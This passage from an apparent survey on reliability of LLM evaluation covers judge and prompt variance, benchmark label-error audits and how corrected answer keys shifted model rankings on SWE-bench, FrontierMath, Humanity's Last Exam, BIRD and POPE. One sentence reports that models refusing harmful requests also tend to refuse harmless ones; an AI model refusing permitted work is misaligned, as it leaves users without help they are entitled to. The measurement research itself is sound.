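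As the number of gradings available for each system grows, it is best to use more judges. For MT-Bench under the general rubric, Anand calculated that the best use of 120 gradings is to have four judges each grade 30 items, and the best use of 1,080 is to have ten judges each grade 108 items. A single run was best for every number of gradings tested.

### Confidence intervals that worsen with more data

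An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the error from the judge and the prompt, so it can become less trustworthy as the sample grows. Messing (2026) demonstrated this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Three judges scored every match under each of five prompt wordings, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value.

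Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the true value only 78% of the time. Adding matches narrows the interval around the average for that judge and wording, which may be far from the average over all 15 combinations. Intervals that included the judge and prompt components contained the true value at least 95% of the time. With many matches, they were wider than needed for this test because they also allow for judges and prompts outside the panel.

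Messing also used variance components to allocate a budget on MMLU, which needs no judge. The pool had 200 questions and four prompt wordings. The method guided by the variance components used all 200 questions before adding wordings. At larger budgets, its typical error was about half that of a method that used as many questions as possible with one wording. Asking each question three times was worse still, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided method.

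The halving applies only when the evaluator has no more questions to add. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and differences between prompts for only 2.7%, so an evaluator who can get new questions should usually do that first. The prompt share depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter, because many of the answers were cut off before giving one. Including that wording and marking those answers wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

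Judges were the largest source of error on the safety benchmark AILuminate. Messing had three judges grade 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. At the original cost, the best design would reduce it by only 9%. These figures describe absolute error, and because Messing's equation has no model-by-judge component, they don't show how often a different judge would change the ranking.

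### Rerunning, replacing and rewording a judge

Most judges repeat their verdicts fairly well. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges at temperature 0 on choosing the better of two responses. For the 16 judges tested repeatedly, agreement between runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. But repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first response 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability on MT-Bench, but its rate of choosing the first response was 19 points away from 50%.

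Replacing the judge with a different model usually matters more than rerunning the same judge. In Anand's data, accessing the same model through another provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement found between different current models. In a separate panel of open models, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Human graders would not remove this disagreement. On SummEval's machine-written summaries, model-by-rater variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the model component for AI judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers.

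Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five models as judges, with five equivalent wordings for each grading task. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 for repeated runs with one wording, but averaged 0.26 to 0.69 across wordings, depending on the task. For people who followed the same reworded instructions, it was 0.80.

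Subasic and colleagues then checked whether rewording changed the ranking of four models, using one fixed judge:

| Grading task | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of replies in everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 40.0% |
| Correctness of answers to questions about a text | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On the correctness task, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. The dialogue ranking never changed, even though dialogue judges were less consistent across wordings (a kappa of 0.28) than correctness judges (0.47). A likely explanation is that rewording made the dialogue judge stricter or more lenient with all the models alike, but Subasic and colleagues did not test this.

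They also recommend combining wordings by keeping only verdicts that more than half of the wordings support. On the Upheld dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. But the rule discards responses without a majority, which are probably the hardest to grade. Using the average for those responses instead gave correlations of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52 on three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the simple average on all responses. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from leaving out difficult cases.

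### Why a high KR-20 does not vouch for the judge

A crossed design needs at least two judges, or two wordings for one judge. The internal-consistency coefficient KR-20 is a quicker check because it needs only one judge and one wording, but it can miss the judge's errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tested KR-20 on verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, which graded short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers stood in for models and the checklist points for items. Claude got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong in the 180 usable answers, yet KR-20 was almost the same as for error-free verdicts.

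KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the same 4.72% error rate, changing only the spread of quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on one set of answers, and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set.

Some errors raise KR-20 instead of lowering it. If a judge is lenient throughout one answer, that answer gains several points together, which affects KR-20 in the same way as a real difference in quality. Claude's errors clustered within answers and questions, and KR-20 was 0.522. Independent errors at the same rates would have reduced it to 0.470 on average.

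Comparing the verdicts with a correct key was more informative, because it showed that Claude accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Without a key, an evaluator can measure disagreement by varying the wording or the judge, but even a crossed design can't detect a bias that every judge shares. In Kishore's simulation, all three graders rewarded longer messages, which increased the apparent differences in quality and so raised the reliability.

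### Few models, wide intervals

The model component is often the least certain part of the calculation, however many gradings there are. If true scores follow a bell curve and the test measures them without error, the 95% interval for their variance is 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate with six models, and 0.68 to 1.63 times with 42 unrelated models. Measurement error and related models widen both intervals. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models and estimated the reliability of a composite safety score at 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

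Estimates for graders and prompts have the same problem. With three graders, Kishore estimated a component of 0.077 for differences in how severely they grade, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings because these are easy to add, but suitable graders are harder to find.

An evaluator can treat a chosen panel of graders as fixed instead of estimating how graders vary in general. In Kishore's example, with four prompts and three graders, this raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.93 to 0.98, because disagreement between the graders no longer counts as error. The higher figure applies only to rankings by those three graders, and a different panel might rank the responses differently.

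## How wrong answer keys and broken tests are found

Someone has to inspect a benchmark's items to find wrong answer keys, because more runs, prompts or judges don't expose them. Specialists can't check every item in a large benchmark, so auditors must choose which ones to review, and that choice affects what they can conclude.

### Types of label error

Plainly wrong keys are often a minority of label errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 items in a benchmark of questions about long documents. Only 26 of those items had a sound question and a wrong answer. Another 19 had questions that could reasonably be read in two ways, with a key that fit only one, and 16 had keys that left out part of the answer or an equally correct form of it.

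*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found similar flaws in nine benchmarks. Two OpenAI audits of programming benchmarks, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found flaws in the tests that grade the code.

| Type | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
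| Wrong key | An amount fell from 156 to 62, but the key gives the change as 60.3% instead of −60.3% | Zhang |
| Several correct answers | A question asks for "total debt", but the company's report lists several kinds of debt separately | Zhang |
| Missing information | A medical question refers to a photograph that the benchmark does not include | Truong and colleagues |
| Test too strict | The tests require a function name that the task never mentions | OpenAI |
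| Test too weak | The tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes | OpenAI |
| Copied error | A reasoning error in GSM8K reappears in a newer dataset built from it | *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* |

Tests that are too weak raise scores, while most of the other flaws lower them.

In agent benchmarks, each part of a task can look correct on its own but not match the others. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instruction named one data file while the reference solution used another. In a second task, the instruction asked for drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script looked for their names. Both errors had passed several rounds of human review.

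### Expert review of a random sample

The simplest way to estimate a benchmark's error rate is to have experts review a random sample of its items. *SALUS* (2026), a study of benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, found 68 errors in 200 random items, a rate of 34% (95% Wilson interval 28% to 41%). A later, corrected release still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

Estimating a benchmark's error rate precisely requires reviewing many items. If 5% of a large benchmark's items are wrong, getting an interval of ±2 percentage points requires reviewing about 460 of them. At an error rate of 34%, it requires reviewing about 2,200, which is more items than many benchmarks have.

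Auditors can reduce the number of reviews needed by concentrating on the items most likely to be wrong. They must then weight each result by the inverse of that item's chance of selection, so that items unlikely to be picked also represent similar items left unreviewed. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested this on 33,403 wildlife records in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. They required an interval that, unlike an ordinary one, stays valid if the auditor stops as soon as it is narrow enough. An existing method that meets this requirement needed a median of 4,021 reviews to reach ±2 points, while their targeted method needed 603.

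Reviewers should work independently at first. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five experienced software engineers review each task that an automated filter had flagged. They judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing an automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. Because they reviewed only flagged tasks, the audit could not count errors that the filter missed.

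Percent agreement can exaggerate how well reviewers agree when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each mark a random 5% of items as wrong will agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Agreement is also an estimate from a sample, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic benchmarks, gives a confidence interval for it.

Auditors also need a rule for disputed items. In the benchmark that Zhang corrected, the key for "how many" questions about absent things was sometimes "0" and sometimes "Not answerable". Where the key was "Not answerable", Zhang also accepted "none" or "0" if the named page or picture exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it, but not if the page itself does not exist. Of the 208 items with that key, 14 met this condition. Another item seemed to meet it in two rounds of review, but an automated check then found an instance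 of the thing that was supposed to be absent.

### Confident learning

Large-scale audits of answer keys began with image datasets and a method called confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe how to find likely errors with an ordinary classifier:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and apply it to the rest, rotating the parts until every item has predictions from a version that never saw its label.
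2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over the items labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an item if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold.

The thresholds adjust for classes where the classifier is generally too confident or too cautious. The counts from step 3 also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

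In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five online workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged items was checked. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flagged items, which implies that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong.

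The method missed many errors. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 6% of the images had confirmed errors. Experts then reviewed a sample of flagged images and a sample of unflagged images. At least two experts judged each image. They agreed on 77% of the images, and the whole group decided the rest. The last row of the table weights the results from the two groups of images by size.

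| ImageNet images | Share of all images | Label wrong, or another label equally right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11% | 41.4% | 28.3% |
| Not flagged | 89% | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| All | 100% | 19% | 9% |

About three quarters of the problems in the third column were in images the method had not flagged. The error rate also depends on the definition of an error, and it doubles if images that show objects from two classes are counted.

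Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an item's true class. The assumption is reasonable for photographs, where people mistake a leopard for a jaguar more often than for an unrelated object. It doesn't suit most language benchmarks, because answer B means something different in every question.

### Auditing only the items that models fail

A quick way to find errors is to review the items that strong models fail. OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks.

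An audit of only the tasks a model fails misses tests that are too weak, since models pass them. It also misses wrong keys that models match, perhaps because they saw the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the release notes where the required feature appeared. An audit of that model's failures would have skipped all 31.

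Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the trade-off on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a complete relabelling by people as the reference. If auditors review a share *f* of the images and find that a share *θ* of those have wrong labels, then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where *π* is the error rate among all images and *c* is the share of all wrong labels that the audit finds. Solving for *c* gives the last column here:

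| Images reviewed | Share of all images | Share with wrong labels | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Images that one classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 60% |
| Images that all 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 20% |

Reviewing only the images that all 66 classifiers fail is efficient, but it overstates the error rate more than fivefold. It also misses about four fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier predicted the same wrong label. The reference relabelling is also imperfect, since a second relabelling disagreed with it on whether the original label was right for 14% of images.

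The result also suggests that people who build hard benchmarks by keeping the items that current models fail may keep many flawed items. Of the images that all 66 classifiers failed, only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised. Most of the rest were mislabelled or showed several objects.

Selecting hard items does not always concentrate errors. ImageNet-A consists of images that a classifier misclassified and people then checked. In a sample of these images, 10% of labels were wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet. This is partly because the classifier could choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a rerun of the selection rule without the later checks, this restriction reduced the number of images selected but did not raise the share with wrong labels.

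Builders can also verify the hard items before release. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Other classifiers scored 22% on the set before verification and 44% after, so the verified set was still hard.

### Correlation with the rest of the test

The response matrix can reveal suspicious items before anyone reads them. If a test measures one ability, stronger models should be more likely to pass each item. An item that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones may have a wrong key.

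The item-total correlation is the correlation between models' results on one item and their total scores, preferably with that item left out of the total. In the invented five-item matrix, models A, B and C score 4, 2 and 1 on the first four items, and only B passes item 5. Item 5 therefore has a correlation of −0.19 with the rest of the test, although three models are far too few to draw a conclusion.

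Truong and colleagues derive the expected sign from the common practice of reporting only an average score. If the average contains everything the results reveal about a model's ability, the one-parameter item response model must hold. For any two items *j* and *k*, the covariance across models is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(P_j(\theta), P_k(\theta)\big) \ge 0$$

because the chance of passing either item rises with ability *θ*. They tested three measures based on this result:

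- The item-total correlation.
- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. This treats each pass or failure as the result of an unseen continuous quantity crossing a threshold, and estimates the correlation between those quantities.
- The scalability coefficient, which compares an item's total covariance with the other items to the amount expected by chance.

Researchers used the tetrachoric correlation to choose 50 items for expert review from each of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, the medical test MedQA and the safety test AIR-Bench. Each benchmark had results from 40 to 91 models. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed flaws in 84% of the 50 items.

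That precision is less impressive if flaws are common throughout the benchmark. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30% were flawed, nearly all because the automatic grader rejected correct answers in another format, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7". About 30% of GSM8K questions picked at random would therefore have been flawed. The three measures flagged partly different items, and none found all the known errors.

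An item's correlation with the rest of a test can mislead when the test measures more than one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. In a test that combined both kinds of request, good items could correlate negatively with the rest.

Precision rose with the number and variety of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

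### The forced-ceiling method

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the ceiling of the four-parameter model, the highest chance of matching the key that any model can reach. The study covers 114 models and seven benchmarks. Four test which of several responses is better, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. The method has four steps:

1. Remove items on which the models' most common answer was tied or invalid, and items on which all models that generate text gave the same answer. This left 19,164 of 20,986 items.
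2. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items that correlate above 0.2 with the rest of their part of the benchmark, so that wrong keys do not distort the scale.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0.
4. Compare how well the two curves explain the item's results, using

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here *ℓ* is the average log-likelihood per model and *d* is the ceiling. The curve rises with ability when the ceiling is 1 and falls towards zero when it is 0, in which case the strongest models almost never match the key. A positive difference means that the falling curve fits better.

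Suppose that 60% of the weaker half of the models match the key but only 10% of the stronger half do. If the models within each half are equally able, a falling curve can fit these rates exactly, with an average log-likelihood of −0.50. If the curve is not allowed to fall, the best fit is a flat line at 35%, which gives −0.65. The difference is 0.15, so the method flags the item.

Estimating the ceiling directly works less well. About two thirds of the estimates were above 0.999, which leaves little basis for ranking items, and the fitting procedure sometimes converged to a poor solution.

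The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys, not counting items without a single best answer. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key is much simpler and reached 91.5%, so the extra modelling helped only slightly at the top of the list.

These figures depend largely on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each answer key and decided which side was right. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but if strong models share a mistaken belief, the method and the reference labels can contain the same mistake.

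The science questions in GPQA Diamond show how this could happen. The method flagged six of 165. On those six, weaker models guessed nearly at random, while stronger models agreed on a plausible alternative to the keyed answer. The six are counted as false alarms in the study because experts wrote and checked the questions. The response matrix alone is not enough to tell a tempting wrong answer from a wrong key.

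Step 1 also removes some of the best candidates, so the researchers inspected by hand the 27 items on which all the text-generating models disagreed with the key. Precision among the top 100 items fell when fewer models were used, from 98% with all 114 to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

### Language models as auditors

Language models can also look for errors by reading the items. Tu and colleagues gave a model each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and asked it to find contradictions. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models cost less than $15. Together the models found 20 of 24 problems that experts had identified independently. The researchers did not systematically check the other findings, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

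*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used five copies of an AI auditor, which flagged 279 of 1,047 medical calculation items as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 65%.

### Circular corrections

Most of these methods rely on disagreement between models and the key, which becomes circular if the same models are then compared on the corrected test. Suppose models A and B each pass 80 of 100 items. Both fail the same 10, and each fails another 10 that the other passes. An auditor reviews only A's failures and, because A's answers look right, deletes five items that B passed. On the remaining 95 items, A scores 84% and B scores 79%. Even if all five keys were wrong, the comparison would be unfair, because nobody checked the keys for the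 10 items that only B failed.

Deleting items that correlate poorly with the rest also raises measured reliability, whether or not their keys are wrong. In the five-item matrix, deleting item 5 raises KR-20 from 0.54 to 0.76 and widens A's lead over B from 20 to 50 points. If the key to item 5 was correct, the deletion removed the test's only evidence of something B can do and A can't.

Circularity may have affected a well-known result in the 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues. On the ImageNet images whose labels they corrected, the small model ResNet-18 ranked last of 34 models with the original labels and first with the corrected ones, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. They suggest that larger models learn the patterns in labelling mistakes. But ResNet-50, which is related to ResNet-18, had flagged the images and proposed the new labels that workers then accepted,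 which probably gave similar models an advantage.

Auditors can reduce this risk by flagging items with models other than the ones they want to compare, and by hiding from reviewers which model gave which answer. They can also mix in random unflagged items and judge them by the same standard. A correction should depend on evidence about the item, not on a model's score, so Zhang published the reasoning for all but 13 of the 106 corrections. Zhang left about 95 other items unchanged where a capable system disagreed with the key but Zhang could not prove the key wrong.

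## What audits found and what corrections did to scores and rankings

Wrong answer keys usually lower every strong model's score, which by itself does not change which model ranks first. The ranking can change when some models match the wrong keys more often than others.

### The arithmetic of wrong keys

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's items have wrong keys. A model passes a share *a* of the sound items, and its answers match a share *c* of the wrong keys. Its observed score is

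$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,c$$

and the observed gap between models A and B is

$$S_A - S_B = (1-e)(a_A - a_B) + e\,(c_A - c_B)$$

If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *e*. With 10% wrong keys, a true gap of 3 points becomes 2.7. If neither model ever matches a wrong key, the items with wrong keys don't help separate the models, so a 500-item benchmark separates them no better than 450 correctly keyed items would.

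Even a model that passes every sound item scores only 1 − *e* + *ec*. When *c* is close to zero, this ceiling is close to 1 − *e*, or 90% in the example.

A difference in *c* can reverse the order. Here 10% of the keys are wrong, and model B appears twice, once without and once with some knowledge of the wrong keys:

| | Sound items passed | Wrong keys matched | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
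| Model A | 90% | 5% | 81.5% |
| Model B | 87% | 5% | 78.8% |
| Model B, knowing some keys | 87% | 40% | 82.3% |

B overtakes A once it matches more than 32% of the wrong answers in the key. It might match them because it saw the answers in training, or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

On a yes-or-no test, a model matches a wrong answer key exactly when its answer is wrong, so *c* = 1 − *a* if the flawed items are as difficult as the sound ones. The gap between two models is then multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, because the better model loses more points on the flawed items.

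### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious flaws in 82, about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description. For example, one task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

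If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was close to that ceiling. But the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month improvement.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. This shows that all three had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points each gained from it, so it is unclear whether the ranking was wrong. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

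Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, software engineers identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

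The best score was 80.3%, although no model could score above 70% if 30% of tasks were impossible to pass. Weak tests explain part of the difference, because they let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves 24.7% with other flaws. If none of those tasks could be passed, the highest possible score would be 75.3%. To score 80.3%, a model would have to pass at least a fifth of them, even if it passed everything else. It could do this by guessing the function name that the tests expect, or by remembering it from training.

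Neither audit gives corrected scores, so they show that the benchmarks are unreliable near the top but not which models they favoured.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its maintainers' estimate of the error rate rose steeply. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously estimated the error rate at 10%. Models had solved 57% of the problems by then, and Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach.

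In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A new version in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some problems that had seemed too hard for the models were therefore probably faulty.

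Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that rankings on the new version were similar and that all scores were higher. This fits the formula if models rarely match a wrong key, which is likely because the answers are specific numbers or formulas that are hard to match by accident. Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 87% on the three easier tiers. On the original version, a model that never matched a wrong key could have scored at most about 58%.

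### Humanity's Last Exam

In an early check of Humanity's Last Exam, the research company FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI, and judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's own experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully.

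In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used subject experts and AI models to review all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so they don't affect scores.

They then tested eight models on the text-only questions, five times each, and found average gains of 7 to 10 points. The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer changed.

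| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
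| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

No model overtook another, but the correction separated two that had been tied and changed the gaps between models. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 5.6 points to 3.5. Most of this change came from the credit models had received on flawed items (*c*, in the fourth column), which was 20% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for GPT-5.2. Comparing the gains on all items with those on the changed items implies that about 26% of the text-only items changed, so this difference accounted for about 1.5 points of the original lead. The rest of the change came from GPT-5.2 doing slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the corrected items.

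The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed items, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the unchanged items. One possible reason for this gap is that the unchanged items include the uncertain ones, many of which may still have wrong answer keys. Another is that AI models helped check answers and propose repairs, which could have favoured versions that current models can solve.

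Wrong answer keys also distort measures of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after correction. The model had often been confident in answers that counted as wrong under the original key.

### Rescoring the same answers

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) studied benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. They kept each model's responses and corrected only the answer key or the scoring program. An earlier audit of MMLU instead tested models again after the correction, which adds random variation between runs to the comparison.

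In a set of 300 tax problems, the program that calculated the reference answers ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Correcting this changed 27 answers:

| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

Correction left the order unchanged but cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 problems to 4. Under the simple rule that wrong answer keys shrink gaps, the lead should have grown slightly. That rule assumes that models do as well on the corrected problems as on the others. Here, Gemma gained credit on 25 of the 27 corrected problems, while Haiku gained credit on 16 and lost it on one.

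Errors in the scoring program can have larger effects. For 96 legal questions about tax amounts, the official program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It marked only 8 or 9 of each model's answers correct. After Xiao and Cai fixed the program, it marked 87 to 91 correct, and Luna went from first place to last. But first and last place were only one answer apart before the fix and four after it, so neither ranking is good evidence of which model is better.

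ConditionalQA is a benchmark of questions about policy documents. Its official scoring program leaves out any question without a prediction. Gemma had no usable prediction for 53 of 285 questions, yet it scored 58.0%, nearly the same as Haiku's 58.6%. Counting missing predictions as failures lowered Gemma's score to 47.2% and left Haiku's unchanged, because Haiku had none missing.

### Text-to-SQL benchmarks

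Text-to-SQL systems turn questions into database queries, and benchmarks grade each query by comparing its results with those of a reference query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 items (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent first flagged suspicious items. The researchers then checked them and looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases.

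An earlier audit by experts at the company Arcwise found errors in only 161 of the same 498 BIRD items, or 32%. The new count is higher partly because the agent found problems the experts had missed. It also depends on a broad definition of error that includes questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. About 30% of the flawed BIRD items had this kind of ambiguity, sometimes alongside other errors.

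To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD items at random and corrected 48 of them, changing the question, the background information, the query or the data as needed. They then tested 16 systems on both versions:

| System | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
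| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the corrections. On 12 of the items where it gained credit, only the reference query had changed, and on 11 of those its original answer matched the corrected reference. In several cases, CHESS's query removed duplicates before counting, a step the annotators had forgotten. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%. On two items it had left out the same step as the annotators, so it lost credit when the references changed.

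With 100 items, two systems near 80% must differ by about 8 points for the gap to be significant, so many of the individual rank changes could be due to chance. The overall reordering is harder to attribute to chance. Rankings on the original 100 items correlated at 0.85 with those on the full set of 1,534, which suggests that the sample was large enough to preserve the general order. After correction, the ranking on the same 100 items correlated at only 0.32 with the original. With 16 systems, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The corrections therefore probably changed the order considerably, but the new ranking is also imprecise.

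The ranking also depends on what auditors correct. When they corrected only the reference queries and left faulty questions unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking after full correction.

### POPE

POPE tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. It asks yes-or-no questions about 500 photographs, with labels from an older image collection. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the photographs. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions.

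The main score on POPE is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that it reports). After correction, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Across all 17 models, the Spearman correlation between the published ranks before and after correction is almost exactly zero.

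This reordering was possible because the original F1 scores were close together, from 85.7% to 90.1%, and because the label errors favoured models that often answered "yes". Most of the wrong labels marked an object as present when it was absent, so these models matched more of them. InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, and the 78B version to 44%.

The rankings by precision and by recall changed much less. Models that readily answer "yes" tend to have high recall and low precision under either set of labels. The correction changed the balance between precision and recall, and therefore which model had the highest combined score.

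### RVL-CDIP and learned errors

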